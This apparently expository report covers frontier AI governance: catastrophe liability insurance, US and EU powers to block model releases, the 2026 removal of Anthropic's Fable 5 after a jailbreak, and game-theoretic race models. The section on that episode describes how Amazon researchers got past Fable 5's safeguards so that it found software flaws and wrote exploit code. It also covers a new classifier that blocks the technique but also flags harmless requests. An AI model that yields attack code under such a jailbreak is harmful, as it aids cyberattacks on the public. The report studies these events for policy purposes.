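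The most developed precedent is the US system for nuclear power, set up by the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers had been unwilling to cover reactors, and companies would not build them while facing unlimited claims. The act requires plant owners to carry insurance and makes them responsible for all damage to the public, but caps what they owe. After a severe release of radiation, they must give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

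The money comes in two layers. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, currently the most it can buy. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, wherever the accident happened, up to about $158 million per reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), that makes

$0.5 billion + (95 × $158 million) = $15.5 billion

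A 5% surcharge on the shared second layer can raise the total to about $16.3 billion, and Congress decides whether to provide more. Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of the worst accidents could wait more than six years for the full amount.

The system has worked for US accidents so far, none of which has exceeded the first layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

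The Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that US law would limit the nuclear industry's liability for a similar accident to $47.8 billion, leaving at least $42 billion for Congress or the victims to cover. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry doesn't pay the full cost of its worst possible accidents. Supporters reply that victims get money faster and more reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits.

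*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a similar system for frontier AI. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophic accidents, whether or not they had been careless, and would have to carry insurance. Trout would cap their liability well above what they could pay on their own, but doubts that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would make them more careful.

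Several features of nuclear power would be hard to copy. There are 95 reactors but only a handful of frontier developers. If six developers had to provide the same $15 billion shared layer, each would owe $2.5 billion. The largest could afford that, but the pool would cover less than a third of $50 billion of harm. Investigators can also trace radiation to a plant much more easily than a cyberattack to a particular model, especially one whose weights are public.

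The price also differs. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year on average for its $500 million of cover, or 0.2% of the amount covered. Trout estimated in 2025, based on conversations with insurers, that AI developers would pay 6 to 10% for a few hundred million dollars of compulsory catastrophe cover. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year.

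### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that could lose $2 billion has a strong reason to find out how a developer works. It can refuse cover, inspect the company, demand precautions and charge more for dangerous practices. For example, it could require an isolated test environment before a developer ran the kind of cyber test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A premium also turns a remote and uncertain loss into a bill that executives have to pay every year. Without that bill, the company that most underestimates the danger may move fastest.

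Insurers have worked to reduce risk in other industries. American car insurers funded crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. The pool that insures US nuclear plants employs engineers to inspect them and bases premiums partly on the findings. The nuclear industry also has its own inspection body. One company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs after this body warned the plant's owners and the regulator about safety problems that managers had ignored.

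Trout thinks AI insurers could be as effective if the government designed the requirement carefully. Only the few leading developers would have to buy insurance, with at least about $2 billion of cover each. The requirement would apply only to named catastrophes, which insurers could not exclude. Developers could not use their own insurance subsidiaries, since that would leave the risk within the company. Trout expects insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer and threaten to make the insurance industry create one if the developers didn't. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this market, though it did not fund the research.

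Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, but the records for AI are little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) found that misinformation dominated reported AI incidents and that lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. Insurers can instead model how an accident might unfold, as they do for nuclear plants, but much of the necessary expertise is inside the AI companies. Trout accepts that pricing each developer's precautions would be difficult, but argues that even a crude premium based on the size of the developer's operations would discourage some dangerous activity.

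AI may also cause many losses at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, and $150 million will almost always cover them. If all the businesses use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. An Aon executive said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one model's failure. Some policies therefore exclude such events.

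Insurance can also make a developer less careful, a problem called moral hazard. If the insurer can't see whether a developer takes a precaution, the premium stays the same either way. A developer that could have paid for an accident itself then has less reason to prevent it. In the evidence Trout reviews, insurance sometimes increased harm from frequent, minor pollution, but it seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution such as oil spills. This evidence supports compulsory cover for catastrophes, if insurers can inspect AI developers as effectively as they inspect storage tanks.

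An insurer can also save money by helping its customer avoid liability without making anyone safer. Trout cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about a break-in secret. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, suggested that insurers might in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally. That could push executives to fix problems, but it could also lead them to avoid liability by discouraging written reports.

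### Harm that money can't cover

A developer can transfer a risk most easily when the losses are modest, largely independent and easy to trace. Examples include copyright claims, damage by one customer's agent and a break-in at a single company. Contracts and insurance can spread these costs, although current policies leave many gaps. A developer can transfer only part of the risk from a flaw that affects thousands of customers at once. Insurers might cover the first few billion dollars, developers could share some of the rest, and a government would have to decide how much to add.

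Transferring risk works badly when nobody can establish which model caused the harm. If a criminal runs a downloaded model, the victims have no account records to trace and may have no developer to sue. The developer also can't update the criminal's copy, so an insurer would achieve little by demanding better safeguards after the release.

Some harm is too large for any payment to repair. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An insurer that was still solvent after an engineered pandemic could pay some of the survivors' costs, but it could not compensate the dead. A developer can reduce such a risk with safeguards and security, or avoid it by not building or releasing the model.

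## Handing the release decision to a government

A developer can give a government one or more of four roles in releasing a model. With early access, officials test the model before other outsiders use it, but the developer still decides what to do about the results. With a say over users, officials can accept or reject individual customers. With a veto, they can stop a release or end one that has begun. With custody, the government holds the weights and controls who runs the model.

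A government can have some powers over a model's release without having others. The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before release because developers agree to it, and it can't block any of them. US officials went much further in June 2026. Within a month they announced a system for early access, forced two models off the market and asked to vet the first customers for a third.

### The order of 2 June

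President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for models with advanced cyber abilities. The agencies develop classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The tests do not cover biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

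The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before the first limited release, the public may wait much longer than 30 days. If Anthropic had given officials 30 days with Mythos Preview and then taken the same nine weeks to reach general release, the public would have gotten access about three months after officials did.

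Trump had planned a 90-day review but cut it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to Chinese ones, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The final order also forbids its use to create any mandatory licence or advance approval. A company faces no penalty for staying out, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. But it might have more trouble winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

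Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for attackers to learn what the government looks for, but it also hides why some models are covered and others aren't. The agencies kept the finished framework confidential too. In a September letter, 28 organisations from across the political spectrum asked Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing the terms only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

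### Three days on the market

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the administration used a different law to remove Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the market. The models had launched on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's best models.

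The two sides describe the next day differently. An administration official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned only a "national security threat". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported White House adviser David Sacks's account that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and he refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

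These accounts are partly compatible, since officials may have pressed Anthropic for hours without showing it their evidence. That evening Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

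Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company cut off everyone. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Checking passports at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that businesses build such models into internal tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee might use one without opening an Anthropic account.

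Amazon's finding probably wasn't the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan recount a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also raised the possibility that China could copy the model by training another one on its answers.

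In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the government's account to a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, because the law didn't require them to.

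### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it confidentially notify a single company that it now needs a licence. It had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter requires no public consultation, so the restriction can take effect the same day.

Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called this odd, because the order applied to foreign nationals from every country and did not explain how the models could be used for military intelligence.

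It is harder to say whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer uses its model. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign colleague the source code of a controlled program is clearly a release, but a Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

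The government could reply that customers can extract much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, as Anthropic itself has warned. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed export rule doesn't cover ordinary finished software, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the government's authority plausible but saw two difficulties. A control on the weights would fit the law best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so the control would mostly affect the company's foreign researchers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Individual answers might also count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but not the whole model unless Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted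 to catch them.

Congress has not settled whether export controls cover remote use of controlled technology. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to such use, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far. A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, challenged Lutnick's order in court on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### What the jailbreak produced

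Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

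Sacks had said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government published no evidence for this when it imposed or lifted the order. Anthropic had an interest in the results of its tests, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat them on the other models. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

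Officials could still reasonably have worried that people who had found one way past the filters would soon find a more dangerous one. But that risk applies to any frontier model, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If attackers could get the same output from a model that stayed on sale, removing Fable 5 would hardly have delayed them.

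Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests from ordinary customers during routine programming and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. The classifier therefore stops Fable 5 from doing something Opus 4.8 can do, and it probably did more to end the dispute than to prevent attacks.

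### The terms for restoring access

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It withdrew the export controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick attributed the decision to Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on procedures for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

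Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments. The company will give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help the government test them. It will quickly notify officials about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research, and work towards a voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

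Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. With an agreed scale, the government and Anthropic might have argued about the jailbreak's score instead of whether to keep the product on sale.

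The episode changed what the June order meant in practice. The order had ruled out mandatory approval, but Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary route. A company can still refuse to give the government early access, but it now knows that export restrictions may follow.

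Giving a government early access does not protect a developer from a recall either. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, officials had a chance to object before millions of people had access, but they acted only after Amazon's warning.

### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the government intervened with Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

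The preview began on 26 June with around 20 partners. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company supplied names and the government gave feedback. Even if officials never formally rejected anyone, OpenAI would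 have been unlikely to ignore that feedback, because it had just watched Anthropic lose two products.

OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three versions, did not reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI used the preview to test its safeguards further and to find out how often they interrupted legitimate work. The company objected to the arrangement as a long-term practice because it kept the model from defenders and other users who needed it.

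CAISI ran additional tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI its approval, and the general launch followed two days later. A White House official denied that it had in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

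Both versions may be legally correct, since OpenAI complied with a request and not an order. But this leaves nobody clearly responsible. If a customer had misused GPT-5.6 after the launch, OpenAI could have pointed to the government's tests, and the government could have answered that OpenAI had made the release decision.

### The White House Accord

The next arrangement gave officials no part in release decisions. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control, all within the companies or paid for by them. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and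 an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The signatories wrote that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

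The accord covers models during training, which neither the June order nor the export controls addressed directly. Audits could therefore catch the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. But if an auditor finds a model dangerous, the company's leaders still decide whether to release it.

### European and state law

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for such models took effect on 2 August 2026.

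The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it then finds a serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It may discuss the problem with the developer first, and it can make the developer's own promises binding. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's court.

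Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but they must notify the Commission when the computing power used in training passes a threshold. The Commission's veto also covers only the EU market, and recall has little effect once people have downloaded a model's weights. European officials could force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from customers in France, but they could not have restored those customers' access in June.

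No US state has a comparable power. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let officials stop a release. In 2024, the state's legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

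New York's legislature included a similar prohibition in the RAISE Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

| Case | Early access | Say over users | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Officials and developer choose the first partners together | None |
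| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Safeguard tests before launch, by Anthropic's account | Licence required for any foreign national | Yes, in effect |
| GPT-5.6 preview | A month of previews, then further tests | Officials reviewed customers' names | White House denies having one, but OpenAI waited |
| White House Accord | None | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Commission can evaluate a model, but a release doesn't depend on it | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
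| California's SB-53 | None | None | None |

### Who should be able to stop a release

The basic argument for giving elected officials the final decision is that the people a dangerous model could harm can vote out a government, whereas they have no vote at Anthropic or OpenAI. The argument is especially strong for companies where the executive who approves a release also has to increase revenue.

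Governments also know things that developers don't. An intelligence agency may know which criminal groups are planning an attack, or that a respectable customer passes information to a hostile state. The South Korean company on Anthropic's list could be an example, if the suspicion was right. Some news reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Secret information can improve a decision, but outsiders can't tell good intelligence from a mistake, and a wrongly suspected company can't easily defend itself.

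In its 12 June statement, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but objected that the government had not used such a process. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* was also written by a supporter of government oversight, and it calls export controls the fastest and least accountable instrument available.

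Critics mainly object that the rules were not public. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials can favour one company over another, and a company that loses has no obvious remedy. Six days after the order, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what standard he had applied, whether other models met it and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

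Anthropic had particular reason to suspect favouritism. Earlier in the year it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that he had been right about the company. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that an open conflict with the administration could have disrupted the sale, which gave officials leverage beyond what export law provided.

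The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are evidence against a simple vendetta toward Anthropic, because the administration was on better terms with OpenAI and still slowed its launch over similar abilities. But OpenAI received a request before its launch and kept its first partners, while Anthropic received a 90-minute deadline, by its own account, and then a threat of prosecution. Most likely, officials had a real security concern and were harsher with a company they distrusted. Written criteria would have allowed people to check whether this explanation is right.

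Foreign customers suffered most from the use of export law, which treated a British hospital and a Russian spy agency alike. On 26 June only US organisations got Mythos 5 back, and four days later Anthropic was still discussing Project Glasswing's foreign partners with the government. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt defenders. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. If allies do that, or turn to Chinese models, US officials will have less influence over which capabilities spread.

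These objections are stronger against the way the government acted in June than against a government veto itself. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei proposed letting a government block any model that outside evaluators find unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism.

The main difficulty with a careful process is that it is slow. A serious jailbreak could spread within hours, before a court or a panel of experts had read the evidence. The law could let officials suspend a hosted model at once but make the suspension expire after, say, ten days unless they presented evidence to an independent body. Anthropic switched off its models less than five hours after the letter arrived, so such an emergency power can work. The power would be useless for open weights, which officials would have to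 examine before publication.

### State custody

A veto on release does not control what a company does with a model internally or stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights. Some people therefore propose that the government take custody of the most capable models or build them itself.

The usual comparison is with nuclear weapons, and CIA director John Ratcliffe made it on the day Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic. In 1946 Congress gave the US government ownership of all fissile material in the country, and companies could not own it until 1964. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that no start-up could safely handle AI far more capable than people. He predicted that the US government would be running a project to build it by 2027 or 2028. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security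 Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission suggested long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies, which could leave the model weights in private hands.

Government custody could improve security. A government can put a model in a classified facility, run background checks on the staff and use its intelligence agencies to watch for spies. Anthropic, by contrast, doesn't promise to single-handedly protect its weights from a state. A single owner could also slow development without losing customers to a domestic competitor.

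But governments lose control of dangerous tools too. The NSA developed EternalBlue, a method of attacking Windows computers, and kept it secret until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted dozens of hospital trusts in England.

Staffing would be another problem. Many of the researchers who build frontier models are not US citizens, and Rozenshtein warned that even a control on access to weights could drive them away. Classified work would exclude more of them. Unlike nuclear weapons, models also have ordinary uses, such as programming and customer service, which a government would have to decide how to handle. If it kept the whole model secret, the public would lose most of the benefits, but if it sold access, it would face the same choices about users and safeguards that companies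 face now.

Custody of the weights would also remove the company as a check on the government. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance because it controlled them, but an agency that held the weights would not need the company's permission. The legal process that critics want for a veto would then have to cover the government's own use of the model, much of which would be classified, as well as its decisions about everyone else's use.

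A national project could alarm other governments as well. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a US Manhattan Project for AI would be difficult to hide and could provoke China into sabotaging it. China might also speed up its own programme, which would put the US government under the same pressure to hurry as the companies it had replaced.

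## What competition does to a developer that holds back

Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The competitor clauses in the companies' safety frameworks rest on the same reasoning.

According to the argument against holding back alone, a developer's rivals are only slightly behind it and won't hold back when it does. While it waits, it loses revenue, staff who want to work on the best models, and influence over governments and the rest of the industry. The dangerous capability still arrives soon afterwards, perhaps from a less careful company, so the world ends up no safer. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would prefer that all developers hold back, but no developer gains by doing so alone.

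At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* before asking why coordination is so difficult.

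### A game with two developers

A small game can model the problem. Two developers, A and B, have each finished a dangerous model and must decide whether to release it without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented and include everything a developer cares about, such as profit, reputation and its own share of any harm.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 4, B gets 14 |
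| A releases | A gets 14, B gets 4 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

If B holds, A gets 14 by releasing and 10 by holding. If B releases, A gets 8 by releasing and 4 by holding. Releasing is worth 4 more to A either way, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both release and get 8 each, although each would get 10 if both held.

A penalty of 5 for releasing reverses the result. Releasing alone now yields 9, which is less than the 10 from holding together, and releasing when the other also releases yields 3, which is less than the 4 from holding. Any penalty above 4 would work. A penalty of 3 would leave the developers worse off than no penalty, because both would still release and end up with 5 each.

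If releasing alone is worth only 9 to begin with, perhaps because customers distrust a company that rushes, A would rather hold when B holds but would still rather release when B releases. Neither developer needs the threat of a penalty to hold, but each has to trust the other to hold too. If A thinks B will hold with probability p, holding is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) to A and releasing is worth 9p + 8(1 − p). Holding is better only if p is above 80%. A developer that is 70% sure that its rival will hold will therefore release, even though both would prefer that both hold.

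Verification could solve this problem by letting each developer check that the other is holding. Verification would not be enough in the original game, where A does better by releasing even when A is certain that B will hold.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly, with each new model. Suppose each warns that it will release every later model if the other releases even once. With the payoffs of the original game, a developer that releases while the other holds back gains 4 now and loses 2 in every later round. Holding back is worthwhile if a developer values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before it. A company that expects the next model to decide the whole race has little reason to care about later rounds.

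People disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central assumption of those who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. It argues that they overestimate the value of winning, underestimate the added danger, and overlook how racing encourages opponents to race. If that is right, the 14 in the table is too high, and the real problem may be trust. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

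### What formal race models add

The game above has only two players and two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety improves a team's chances. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

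Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse ÷ μ. The cost is ε ÷ n, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and its AI is now riskier. The gain and the cost balance when

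s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
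| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, more teams make the race more dangerous. Less enmity and a higher μ, meaning that skill matters more than cutting corners, make it safer. Surprisingly, information increases the danger. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes very little care.

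In this model, however, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can stop, see whether a rival stops too, and then decide what to do. Fudenberg and Koh allow this in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Each firm weighs the profits it would gain from further development against the risk of losing them all. For example, if another month of development would permanently raise profits by 2% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, the firm continues. It wants to stop once the monthly risk reaches 2%, provided its rival stops as well.

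If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past that point. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster is certain. Information therefore makes the race safer in this newer model, because learning that a rival has stopped gives a developer a reason to stop too. Armstrong and colleagues' result differs because their model concerns information about how close rivals are, and learning that a rival is close gives a developer a reason to hurry. The exception in the newer model is when each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational. Faster news can then encourage each to wait for the other to stop first.

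In Fudenberg and Koh's model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a constant speed, and disaster is a risk whenever the best AI model is ahead of it. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, keeping pace is still an equilibrium but racing is not. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour keeping pace.

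The threshold for caution can still be alarmingly high. In this model, both firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together once the yearly risk exceeds

(1 − g) × (α − β)

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum development speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the threshold is about 10% a year. Shareholders might accept a one-in-ten yearly risk of losing their investment, but the public would hardly accept the same risk of catastrophe. The firms in the model count only their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also cared about the harm to society.

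Keeping a model inside the company also makes pacing harder, because it hides the model's capabilities and a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. A developer may withhold a model out of caution, but its rivals can't easily distinguish that from a secret attempt to get ahead.

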